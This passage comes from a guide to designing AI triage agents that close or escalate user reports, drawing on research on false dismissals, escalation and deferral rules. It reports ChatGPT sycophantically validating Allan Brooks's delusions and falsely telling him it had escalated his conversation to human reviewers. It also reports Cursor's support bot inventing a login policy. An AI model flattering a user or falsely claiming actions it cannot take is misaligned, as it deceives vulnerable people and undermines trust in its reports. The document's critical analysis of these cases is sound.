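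The challenger and the judge probably contributed less to catching attacks than the design suggests. All 31 times they overturned the investigator's proposal, they correctly closed a harmless alert it had wanted to escalate, so they never caught an attack it had proposed to close. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system while processing less than a fifth as much text. The investigator's instructions may explain most of the improvement. They describe a wrong closure as the more serious mistake and call for trying other search terms and time windows when a search finds little or nothing.

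The test was also narrow. Two detection rules, both for faulty requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attacks and raised no false alarms, although nobody could have known this in advance. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, which is worrying because it suggests that AIDA may miss unusual cases.

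In a second scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks. It missed the other because the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing except the original alert. The challenger and the judge saw only what the investigator had collected, and they accepted that result. A separate reviewer is therefore little help if it doesn't notice that the search was too narrow.

### What changes when a person writes the report

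A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence against a person's report than against a security alert. An alert gives an exact time, machine and event, but a person may remember the wrong day, use the wrong name for a product or describe a screen that no log records.

Both of the judge's standards would also cause harm at a help desk. The judge can close an alert that shows no sign of an attack, but a message can look routine even when its writer is in danger. It also escalates an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. At a help desk, one worrying sentence from a customer should be enough for a person to read the message, even if no record supports what the customer wrote.

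If a search finds nothing, the agent can ask the user what they saw, which is often the quickest way to fix the search.

Three parts of the design carry over to reports from people who appear confused or delusional: searching again after an empty result, writing down the reason for closing, and using a separate challenger. No published experiment seems to have tested them on such reports, so the 3.1% figure can't be used to estimate how many an agent would miss.

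### Whether a fault is real, and whose it is

Agents also close reports of real bugs because the cause lies outside the project. Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, gave six models 428 reports from JavaScript projects. Half described no bug, a quarter described a bug in the project's own code, and a quarter described a real bug with an outside cause, such as other software the project relies on.

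With three prompts each, the models made 1,926 judgments on bugs caused outside the project's code, and they wrongly answered "not a bug" in 609 (32%). They made the same mistake in only 185 of 1,926 judgments (10%) on bugs in the project's own code. In about a quarter of the 609 cases, the model's written explanation included the right answer before ending with the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues found that models often changed their answer because the project was not responsible for the cause.

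Their remedy was to ask first whether the fault was real, and only then where it came from. A different model rechecked every "not a bug" decision, because a model rechecking its own decision often repeated it. The best version recognised 75.7% of outside bugs, compared with 68.2% for the most accurate single prompt.

The recheck itself did little. Across the six models, it corrected 55 decisions and made 41 correct ones wrong. Gupta and colleagues had earlier made a larger gain by deleting one instruction from the original prompt, about when to blame other software, which raised the share of outside bugs the models recognised by 9 to 36 percentage points. An organisation that gives its agent a list of reasons to close reports should test the agent with and without each one, since a rule that looks sensible may be causing false dismissals.

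### Checking the facts

A model judges a report much better when it can test the claim. *ISSUELIGHTER* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up the reporter's version of a program, runs commands and reads the documentation before deciding whether the report is valid. With GPT-5, the agent was right on 96.2% of 442 reports from three Python projects, compared with 78.5% when the same model only read the text. Each check took about two minutes and cost less than five cents.

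Only about three of the agent's 17 errors were valid reports that it dismissed. Two of the 17 occurred because differences in the software setup kept the agent from reproducing the fault. These two were probably false dismissals, since the agent treats a bug it cannot reproduce as invalid. The true number of false dismissals could be higher, because Ran and colleagues took the maintainers' response as the correct answer, so a real fault that nobody managed to reproduce would count as invalid.

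The agent also judged four reports valid after the maintainers had closed them. Ran and colleagues filed new reports with the agent's evidence, and the maintainers accepted all four and changed the projects.

Banks face a similar problem with alerts about possible money laundering. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) used artificial transactions to compare several ways of sorting these alerts. Its combined score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a system catches more suspicious alerts and makes fewer false escalations.

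| System | Suspicious alerts caught | Escalations that were correct | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 78% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Older classifier using account statistics | 66% | 42% | 0.51 |
| Older classifier using links between accounts | 71% | 46% | 0.56 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73% | 49% | 0.59 |
| The same, with counterfactual checks | 75% | 53% | 0.62 |

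Given only a summary of the alert and some of the transactions, the language model did worse than both older classifiers, and 38% of the evidence it cited did not exist. It did better than both once it could retrieve customer records, bank policies and similar past cases.

Before closing a report, a triage agent can test its reason with a counterfactual check, which changes a fact to see whether the decision changes. For example, the system can remove the evidence that the agent cited as decisive and run the agent again. If the agent gives the same decision for the same reason, it probably wasn't relying on that evidence.

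The fixed thresholds had the worst combined score but missed the fewest suspicious alerts. An organisation that is mainly worried about false dismissals should look at the share of real cases caught, because a system can have a good combined score and still close too many alerts. These results come from simulated data, so the exact figures may not hold in a real bank.

### When in doubt, keep the report open

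Another safeguard is to treat every doubtful report as valid. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) tested ten models with this instruction on 75 bug reports about EDK II, a project that develops software for starting a computer. Only four reports were invalid. The best model found one of them on average, and the other nine found none.

The rule added very little work for this project, since the staff read only three reports that an ideal agent would have closed. It would add far more at a project like curl, where few of the security reports in 2025 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Such a team can limit the rule to reports of serious harm, where the R/M threshold is very low. Even with the instruction, the best model was wrong about half of the few reports it rejected, although two reports are too few to say much about its error rate.

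An agent should also be careful about treating past closures as evidence. Gön and colleagues reread a random sample of 302 reports that the maintainers of the Brave web browser had closed under labels for invalid reports. They judged that 60 of them (19.9%) described real defects and that another 23 had too little information to judge. The researchers often disagreed at first, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, an agent that closes a report because staff closed five similar ones may be repeating their mistake.

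### A closing checklist

These results suggest a list of checks for an agent to complete before it closes a report:

1. State what the person observed, and name the record that should exist if they are right.
2. Search for that record. Note whether the search found nothing, failed to run, or covered a period for which the organisation keeps no records.
3. After an empty result, search again with other names, a wider range of dates and any connected systems.
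4. Use the same search to look for something that is known to exist. If it doesn't find that either, ignore the empty result.
5. Decide whether the problem is real before deciding who caused it.
6. Write down a positive reason for closing, such as what the person saw and why it was harmless. "We found nothing" is not enough, and neither is "we closed a similar report last year".
7. Give the original message, the evidence and the proposed reason to a separate agent, and ask it what is missing. Leave out the first agent's reasoning.
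8. Check whether the writer may need help, whatever the answers to the other questions.

If the agent can't complete one of these checks, it keeps the report open and either asks the reporter a question or passes the report to a person. Time and cost are rarely good reasons to skip the checks for a report of serious harm. AIDA's full procedure took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert.

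### The checklist and the app that reads thoughts

The woman who believed her calendar app was reading her thoughts said it showed her hospital appointment on Tuesday. If it did, the app's records should contain an entry for the appointment that was visible on her phone that day.

Suppose the agent first searches for entries that she created on Tuesday with the word "hospital" in the title, and finds none. Any of the five original ALERT-BENCH agents would probably have closed the report then. The checklist requires another search, so the agent looks for every entry that the app displayed on Tuesday, regardless of who created it or when. It finds one called "Dr Osei, 10:15", which her mail program created the week before from the hospital's confirmation email.

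Her private appointment is in a calendar that her former husband can see, which is a real problem even if the agent decides that the app works correctly and the mail program is responsible. The agent escalates the report as a possible privacy fault and tells the recipient that she has not slept since Tuesday and may be unwell.

If the wider search also finds nothing, the agent looks up an entry that another customer is known to have seen that Tuesday. If that entry is missing too, the company may keep display records for only a day or two, and the empty search isn't evidence for or against her claim. The agent can then ask her for a screenshot or the words she saw on the screen.

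If complete records show that the app displayed only a dentist's appointment she had typed in herself, the agent has positive evidence for closing the technical part of the report. The separate agent might still ask whether she uses a second device or account. Whatever the answer, a person should read her message.

### Faults that come and go

Some real faults appear only occasionally, and an agent can easily mistake them for the user's imagination. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 50 attempts. Someone who tries ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. If they started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the fault existed, ten clean attempts should lower their estimate only to 45%. They would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

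More attempts don't help if the test leaves out the condition that triggers the fault. A tester could have started a thousand new Claude Code sessions without seeing the bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

Software projects nevertheless close many reports because nobody could reproduce the problem. Of the 8,289 Brave reports with labels for invalid reports, 712 had a label giving this reason. Gön and colleagues recommend asking such reporters for the exact steps, what they expected, what happened and details of their device. If the reporter has already given all this and the fault comes and goes, they suggest advising the person to try again later. That may be reasonable for a browser tab that fails to load, but it is poor advice for someone who is frightened of the device, and it gives the company no new information.

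If the agent can't reproduce a fault, it should set up a way to record it the next time it happens. Suppose the fault is a hospital appointment that appears on a woman's phone about once a week, and only when the phone reconnects after losing its signal. An engineer with a good connection will never see it. The agent can ask her to note the time whenever the appointment appears, and with her permission, the company can have the app log in detail what it displays. The agent marks the report "not reproduced", lists what it has tried and sets a date to check the records. It also compares new reports with this one, since another customer might mention the lost signal.

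The recording also gives the agent a fair way to close the report later. If the appointment appeared at random about once a week, the chance of four weeks without it would be less than 2%. Four weeks with no recorded appearance are therefore good evidence that the fault has stopped or was never there, as long as the recording was working and her phone lost its signal as often as before. If the company never set up a recording, four weeks without a message from her may only mean that she stopped reporting it.

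## When to bring in a human, and which one

The woman who believes her calendar app reads her thoughts needs help from both an engineer and a colleague trained in mental health. The engineer can find the shared calendar and cut off her former husband's access, but may not know how to talk to someone who hasn't slept for days. The mental health colleague can do that, but can't read the app's records. If the agent sends her message to only one of them, she gets the other's help only if the person who received it notices the need and forwards the message.

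### Three routes that run at once

The agent can escalate a report in up to three ways at once. It can send the technical claim to someone who can test it, refer concerns about the writer to trained staff, and start an emergency procedure if there is immediate danger. The time limits below are suggestions for a company with a staffed help desk.

| | Technical claim | Concern for the writer | Immediate danger |
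|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The agent finds support for the claim or can't complete the closing checklist | A sentence suggests illness, despair, neglect or exploitation | The message suggests a plan or act of self-harm or violence, a child at risk, or a person who can't keep themselves safe |
| **Time limit** | One working day if the fault may be harming people now, otherwise a week | A person reads the message the same day and decides how soon to act | A person on duty reads the message within 15 minutes, day or night |
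| **What the agent hands over** | What the writer observed, in their own words, and the results of every search | The whole original message, earlier messages and contact details | The original message, its time of arrival, and any known phone number or location |
| **Who may close the case** | The person who tested the claim, with a written reason | A trained member of staff | The duty manager, once someone able to help confirms that they have taken over |

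The engineer and the trained colleague each have to finish their own check, whatever the other finds. The colleague still has to ask the woman about her sleep if the engineer finds no shared calendar, and the engineer still has to look for the leak if the woman says she is feeling better.

If nobody accepts a case within the time limit, the system alerts the next person on the rota. The agent should tell a user that it has passed on a report only after the receiving system confirms receipt, because ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his conversation when it had not. A distressing story can be fraudulent, so the agent should not be able to move money, reset a password or unlock an account in response to one.

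A volunteer software project can't staff all this, but it could name one person to read worrying messages and keep a list of crisis services. It should not promise a response at night.

### The rule for asking a person

Under a rule that the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out in 1970, a classifier passes a case on instead of deciding it when the expected loss from deciding is at least as high as the loss from passing it on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which either kind of error has a loss of 1 and asking has a loss of 0.2. With those values, a triage agent would close a report with less than a 20% chance of being real, accept one with more than an 80% chance, and ask a person about anything in between. The agent doesn't need a precise estimate of that chance, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If asking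 had a loss above 0.5, the agent would never ask, because guessing would always have a lower expected loss.

The R/M rule is a version of this for cases where a missed problem costs far more than a review. In their simplest form, both rules assume that the person always gets the answer right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result "learning to defer". The agent passes a report on when

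agent's expected loss > human's expected loss + cost of asking

For example, a model may be bad at detecting a form of skin cancer that lacks pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the rule to several experts, each with their own error rate and fee. Suppose a privacy leak would do £5,000 of harm if nobody caught it, and the agent is about to close the report:

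| Who decides | Chance of missing a real leak | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 4% | £200 | £0 | £200 |
| A support clerk who can't see the logs | 3.8% | £190 | £20 | £210 |
| A privacy engineer | 0.5% | £25 | £120 | £145 |

Asking the clerk is worse than asking nobody, even though the clerk is slightly more accurate than the agent. Asking the engineer is worth six times the clerk's fee. But if the question is whether the writer is suicidal, the engineer may do no better than the agent, and a psychiatric nurse would be worth paying for. A single queue can't send these different questions to different people.

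A human can help without taking over the whole case. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that asking an expert is worthwhile when the answer is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee. The agent could ask the engineer only whether anyone else can see the calendar, which might take five minutes and cost £10.

Madras and colleagues also considered biased humans. If a doctor is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer to that doctor less often on cases from that group. If a help desk's general support staff tend to dismiss anyone who sounds psychotic, it can instead send such reports straight to the person who can check the claim. Madras and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision-makers whose flaws they had chosen. A real company would have to estimate its staff's error rates from old reports whose outcomes it knows, and few companies are likely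 to have done this.

### Why stated confidence is a poor trigger

All of these rules need an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots' stated confidence was almost useless for this, although asking for it is the easiest way to get an estimate.

One study tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 invented psychiatric cases, which included psychosis, mania, dementia and eating disorders. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them. The correct answer for each case was routine care or an assessment within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, or immediately. Each chatbot read one message at a time, chose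 one of these four answers and stated its confidence.

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The rate was 52% in the ChatGPT Health study, which used different cases. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent.

The chatbots rated their confidence as "high" in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies. A company that escalated every case rated below "high" would have given its staff about 73 extra cases to read, none of them a missed emergency. High confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in general. The chatbots gave only 888 correct answers, so at most about 56% of their highly confident answers were right.

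Weilnhammer and colleagues also read the chatbots' reasons for the 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots had often identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but gave the less urgent answer because the message mentioned no suicidal intent or current violence. An emergency trigger that covers only threats and suicide plans would fail in the same way, so the trigger in the table of routes also includes people who can't keep themselves safe.

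In cases that could wait a day or two, the chatbots called for immediate assessment 47.6% of the time. A person should therefore read the message before anyone calls the police or an ambulance, since an unexpected police visit could terrify someone who already feels persecuted.

These results probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy in one respect, because every message contained all the facts needed for the right answer. A customer who writes three angry lines about a phone bill leaves out most of those facts. The right answers were also debatable. When 50 clinicians rated the cases, two rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average. The chatbots missed 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians called emergencies.

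Comparing two models' answers is a better signal than asking one model how sure it is, but it has limits. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested older and smaller models on 300 real messages to an online medical service. They simulated a rule that accepts an answer if two models agree and otherwise sends the message to a person. Depending on the pair of models, 32 to 42.7% of messages went to a person. Agreement was reliable for messages that needed only self-care, but when two models agreed that a message needed urgent review, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li conclude that a person should review every message that the models label urgent or an emergency, even if the models agree.

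### Setting the threshold from past cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system's probabilities are exactly right. When the probabilities are estimates, the paper recommends setting the threshold from measured results. A company can run its agent on old reports whose outcomes it knows and count how many real problems and how many false alarms the agent would escalate at each possible threshold. It then chooses the threshold at which missed problems and false alarms do the least total harm. Vercel's agents can close reports at a confidence score of 80, and Vercel needs a check like this to learn how often they are right at that score.

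The 15-chatbot study suggests this could work. The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent, and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between the four answers. Adjusting those cutoffs for each chatbot made it more accurate without making it miss more emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the adjustment only on new wordings of the same cases, so it might not work as well on new cases.

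One threshold may not suit every kind of report. Hendrickx and colleagues note that using a single threshold means assuming the system's confidence is equally accurate everywhere. At a confidence score of 80, an agent may be right 95% of the time about double charges but half the time about claims of surveillance. The company would then need a higher threshold for closing surveillance claims.

A system may decline to decide because a case is ambiguous, with good evidence on both sides, or because the case is unlike anything it has seen before. Strange reports are often of the second kind, and an agent may be very confident about them without a good basis for its answer. It therefore needs a separate check for how closely a new message resembles reports it has handled correctly, and it should send any message that resembles none of them to a person.

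### The unit that reads letters to the Queen

Public figures receive many disturbed letters, which in Britain are assessed by the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre. The police and the National Health Service opened it jointly in London in 2006. It deals with people who are obsessively preoccupied with a public figure or a grievance. Its own evaluation (Garratt and James, 2010, in *The Stalking and Harassment of Public Figures*) describes a staff of nine police officers, a civilian office worker, four full-time psychiatric nurses, and three part-time psychiatrists and psychologists.

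A police officer and a mental health worker assess each new case together, so they consider both the danger to others and the writer's health from the start. If they think the writer needs treatment, they contact the writer's family doctor or local psychiatric team. The Centre cannot detain anyone under mental health law, and local services make their own decisions about care.

One man twice posted white powder to the Prime Minister. The powder was harmless, but each time an emergency team responded and the sorting office shut down. When two of the Centre's staff visited him, he told them that foreign agents were poisoning his food and that he had sent samples because he knew the government would analyse them. His local psychiatric team adjusted his treatment for schizophrenia, and the incidents stopped.

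Another case shows how a routine reply can miss a serious risk. A man abroad wrote to the Queen asking for permission to kill people who annoyed him. He wrote to another royal family about his concerns at the same time, and they sent him a souvenir pack. The Centre contacted psychiatric services in his city, and he told them he thought he would be obliged to kill a small girl who lived next door. He now receives psychiatric care.

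Mental health workers can also notice physical illness. A woman who called herself "Lady" had been giving large sums of money to public figures, and her brother said she had once taken lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. The Centre's staff suspected lithium poisoning, and when she later collapsed, they told the hospital of their suspicion. The hospital found severe lithium poisoning.

Garratt and James followed the first 100 cases that the Centre rated as medium or high concern. Local services admitted 57 of these people to hospital, 53 of them against their will, and community psychiatric teams took on another 26. By the end of the study period, the Centre rated 80 as low concern. The behaviour that led to the referral stopped in 94 cases.

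These results are encouraging, but the Centre was judging its own work and had no comparison group. People come to its attention when their behaviour is at its worst, so some would have calmed down anyway. *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment* (2016) used police and health records to compare 100 people before and after the Centre intervened. It found significantly fewer worrying messages, approaches and police call-outs over periods of up to two years. This is better evidence than the Centre's own ratings, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the Centre.

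The people in the first study also differed greatly from most help desk customers. Two-thirds came to attention mainly because they had approached a public figure or a protected building, and only 19% did so mainly because of what they had written. A company that expected half of its disturbed correspondents to need a hospital would treat many harmless people as dangerous.

The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre's way of limiting its workload is easier to copy. According to its *FAQs*, the Centre receives about 1,000 referrals a year, takes further action on about half, and works intensively on about 150. It does not accept people simply because they are mentally ill, since that would overwhelm it. Police forces and the offices of public figures filter cases first, using criteria that the Centre's staff teach them. The Centre still passes a few low-risk cases to local services when it is urgently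 worried about the person's welfare.

The Centre also doesn't try to predict who will become violent. Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020), in *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*, call that task hopeless and say the aim is to help the wider group from which violent people come. A triage agent has even less information than the Centre, so it should judge whether a message needs a trained reader and leave any prediction of violence out of the record.

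### How hotline staff overrode wrong scores

Escalation helps only if the person who receives the report judges it independently. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. A clerk who opens a case marked "low urgency, 94% confident" may look for reasons to agree and move on.

The best evidence that people can resist this comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The software labeled the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered a fault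 that had fed wrong data into some of the scores.

This gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a rare chance to see what staff do when a machine is wrong in real cases. They compared the score that staff had seen with a recalculated one:

| Calls | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
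| Displayed score of 11 to 15, but too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, other calls | about 30% |

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and their extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among the investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

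De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The staff had heard or read the original call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The software also displayed a number without an explanation, and an explanation might have persuaded them not to check. The researchers couldn't test these reasons because they were studying past decisions.

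Human reviewers may defer too readily to a triage agent's judgment, a tendency called automation bias. The agent gives them a fluent summary and a list of reasons, and new staff may never have sorted reports without its help. A company can reduce the problem by having reviewers read the original message and write down a first judgment before they see the agent's. It can also mix in some reports without a recommendation, so that reviewers stay in practice. Time pressure makes automation bias worse, so targets for cases per hour would undermine these measures.

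In Allegheny County, a person considered every call in the study, and staff chose to investigate around 30% of those with the lowest scores. A triage agent, by contrast, closes some reports before anyone sees them. Better screens can't fix this difference, because reviewers can't override a decision on a report that never reaches them.

### Keeping the queue short enough to read

A low threshold for concern can easily produce more work than a small team can do. Suppose a company receives 5,000 reports a day, five of them from people who urgently need help. An agent that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others sends about 105 reports a day to the welfare team. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 17.5 hours. If the agent wrongly flags 10%, the team gets about 505 reports and 84 hours of work a day. Reviewers would then start to skim, and might well miss some of the five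 urgent reports.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe a simple way to control the load by escalating a fixed share of cases, starting with those the system is least sure about. This suits technical claims, because most of them can wait until the next day, but it is dangerous for the other two routes. If the limit is 100 messages and 130 people are in trouble after a bad outage, the agent would fail to escalate 30 of them because of a figure someone chose months earlier.

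Having a trained person quickly read each flagged message is safer than raising the threshold for flagging. That person can often tell within a minute that "this app is killing me" is a joke and move on to the next message. The company should also track how long flagged messages wait. If the wait exceeds the limit, it can move staff from the technical queue or make the agent's trigger more precise. Raising the threshold without checking which messages it would exclude only hides the staff shortage.

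### The privacy cost of noting an illness

When an agent writes "possible psychosis" on a support ticket, it creates a sensitive record about someone who asked for help with an app. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data as information that reveals something about a person's physical or mental health. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The rule applies even if the company only guessed. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, in that case a person's sexual orientation, gets the same protection.

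If a triage agent labels a user as mentally ill, the label will often be wrong, because few of the users who write in have such an illness. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a user who never learns about the label can't correct it.

The agent can refer a user to a human without naming a condition. For the calendar user, it can quote "I haven't slept since" and ask a trained colleague to read the message. The quotation may still count as health data, but it contains no diagnosis, and the colleague can assess what the user wrote. The company should keep the referral note separate from the customer's main account, let only the people handling the concern see it, and delete it on a fixed date after they close the case. It should never use the note to decide on credit, prices or whether to believe the customer's next complaint.

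The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre has a similar barrier within its team. Its health workers can obtain medical information about a person, but may disclose it to their police colleagues only when there is a risk of harm to others. Similarly, an engineer checking a calendar needs to know which entry to look for, but not that the customer may be ill. If the engineer has to contact her, a trained colleague can make the call or advise on what to say.

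The strongest argument against such limits is that they could delay help. The GDPR allows a company to use health data to protect someone's life if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Someone in a crisis may be ill and still able to consent, so this exception won't cover every case. British law also has a provision for safeguarding people at risk. Before the first emergency, the company's lawyers should settle which rules apply, because the person on duty can't work this out in 15 minutes.

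### What the attorneys general asked for

Sometimes the company's own product has contributed to the user's delusion, so the message describes both a product fault and a person who may need help. On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) counts 42 attorneys general and 13 companies. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists Microsoft, Apple and Replika among the recipients.

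The letter asked for independent audits, safety tests before release and better incident reporting. According to the news site Storyboard18, it asked companies to develop and publish "detection and response timelines for sycophantic and delusional outputs". It also asked for procedures to notify users of harmful outputs.

The attorneys general warned in their letter, which is not itself a law, that these outputs might already be illegal. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, they consider the outputs "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. They also pointed to existing state laws that require companies to warn users of risks and forbid them from marketing defective products.

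Eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, have since sued OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encourages paranoia (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*). In early December 2026, state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to do more to stop people from using chatbots to plan gun violence (ABC News, 2026, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*).

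The letter concerns what chatbots write, but companies will often learn about it from reports that a triage agent reads. If the mother in Utah who wrote to the Federal Trade Commission had reached OpenAI, her message would have required an engineer to examine her son's conversations with ChatGPT, a trained person to contact her the same day, and perhaps the emergency procedure. A company that publishes a response time should count from when such a message arrives. If it counts from when a person first reads the message, its figures will omit any report that the agent wrongly closed.

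## What to tell the person who sent the report

A company that counts its response time from when a message arrives still has to decide what to write back. A poor reply can strengthen a false belief or persuade someone to drop a report of a real fault.

### Allan Brooks's report

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, the Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT about pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts how the chatbot persuaded him over the next 19 days that he had invented a new kind of mathematics, in which numbers change over time. It told him that their work had broken modern encryption and urged him to warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, Canada's federal police and others. Only a cryptography expert replied, sent him some puzzles and then stopped responding.

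The lack of answers frightened him. On 17 May ChatGPT told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began to look out for a black van. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, filed by his lawyers, ChatGPT also said that people weren't responding because his discoveries were so serious. A week later, silence made him doubt the whole theory. He had told dozens of junior researchers that he had decoded a message from aliens, and none of them replied. An organisation that ignores a strange message can't predict how the sender will interpret the silence.

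Brooks had doubts throughout. His lawyers count more than 50 occasions when he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and allege that it reassured him every time. When his brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks played down the theory in front of him. On 24 May he described his discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, as a neutral hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. He passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until he accepted that none of it was true.

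He then told ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later assured him that "Someone real is reviewing this". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the full exchange of more than a million words. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Adler knew ChatGPT could not escalate conversations when he worked there, but found its claims so convincing that he asked the company whether this had changed. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. ChatGPT also could not tell whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

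Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", and offered full transcripts. He received several automated replies. Adler found the support team's answers largely generic or misdirected, including advice on changing the name the chatbot called Brooks. Nobody passed the case to the company's safety team. A support agent eventually wrote that the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement".

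After sending false warnings to governments for over a week, he sent OpenAI an accurate report. The warnings and the report would both have mentioned broken encryption and security agencies, so an agent that reacted to those themes would probably have closed the accurate report too. Yet anyone with the chat log could have confirmed within minutes that ChatGPT had told him he was not delusional and had claimed to escalate the conversation.

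OpenAI also had software that could have helped. Adler took classifiers that the company had published and ran them on one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They flagged 83% of those messages for over-validating Brooks, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling him he was unique. The rates varied between conversations, so this one may be among the worst.

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive in November 2025. His lawyers allege that the company cut safety testing short and deliberately made ChatGPT addictive and deceptive. OpenAI had not filed a defence by March 2026, when it called his experience "incredibly heartbreaking". It had earlier told Nolan that newer versions respond better to people in distress. The Tech Justice Law Project makes one weak argument, that ChatGPT's list of the harms Brooks had suffered is a sign that OpenAI knew about them. A chatbot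 can produce such a list without any employee having read the conversation.

In *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, Wilkins summarises Adler's advice to stop misleading users about what the AI can do and to staff support teams with people trained for such cases. A triage agent can make its own claims easier to trust by including a reference number from the team that received the report. The user can then ask a human whether the number is genuine.

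### The support bot that invented a policy

In April 2025 Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, was logging users out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that "Sam" in customer support told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI agent, and the policy did not exist. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised on Reddit and said it was investigating a bug. eWeek reports that he later blamed a security update, and Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* mentions a fault in how the software managed logins, which the update could have introduced.

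The users had described the problem correctly, but the agent presented the fault as a deliberate rule. Programmers compared their experiences online and exposed the mistake within days. A person who already doubts her own memory might have believed the agent and stopped reporting the problem, and someone who thinks the company is working against him might have seen the new rule as proof.

An agent should call something "expected behaviour" only if it can quote the published sentence that says so. An ordinary program can then check that the sentence exists. This would catch an invented policy, but the agent could still quote a real policy that has nothing to do with the fault. The agent therefore also has to compare the policy with what the user saw.

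The name "Sam" also led some users to think a person had written to them. An agent should say that it is an AI, especially to someone who already suspects that people are deceiving them.

### What clinical guidance advises

Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019) is a guide for members of the public helping someone with psychosis. It recommends acknowledging the person's feelings and accepting that the experience is real to them, without confirming or denying the belief. Helpers should not pretend to agree, try to reason the person out of the belief, or act alarmed by it. The guide also advises against using the word "psychosis", guessing at a diagnosis, or claiming to fully understand what the person is going through. Helpers should make clear what they are willing and able to do and, if the person is paranoid, announce each step before taking it.

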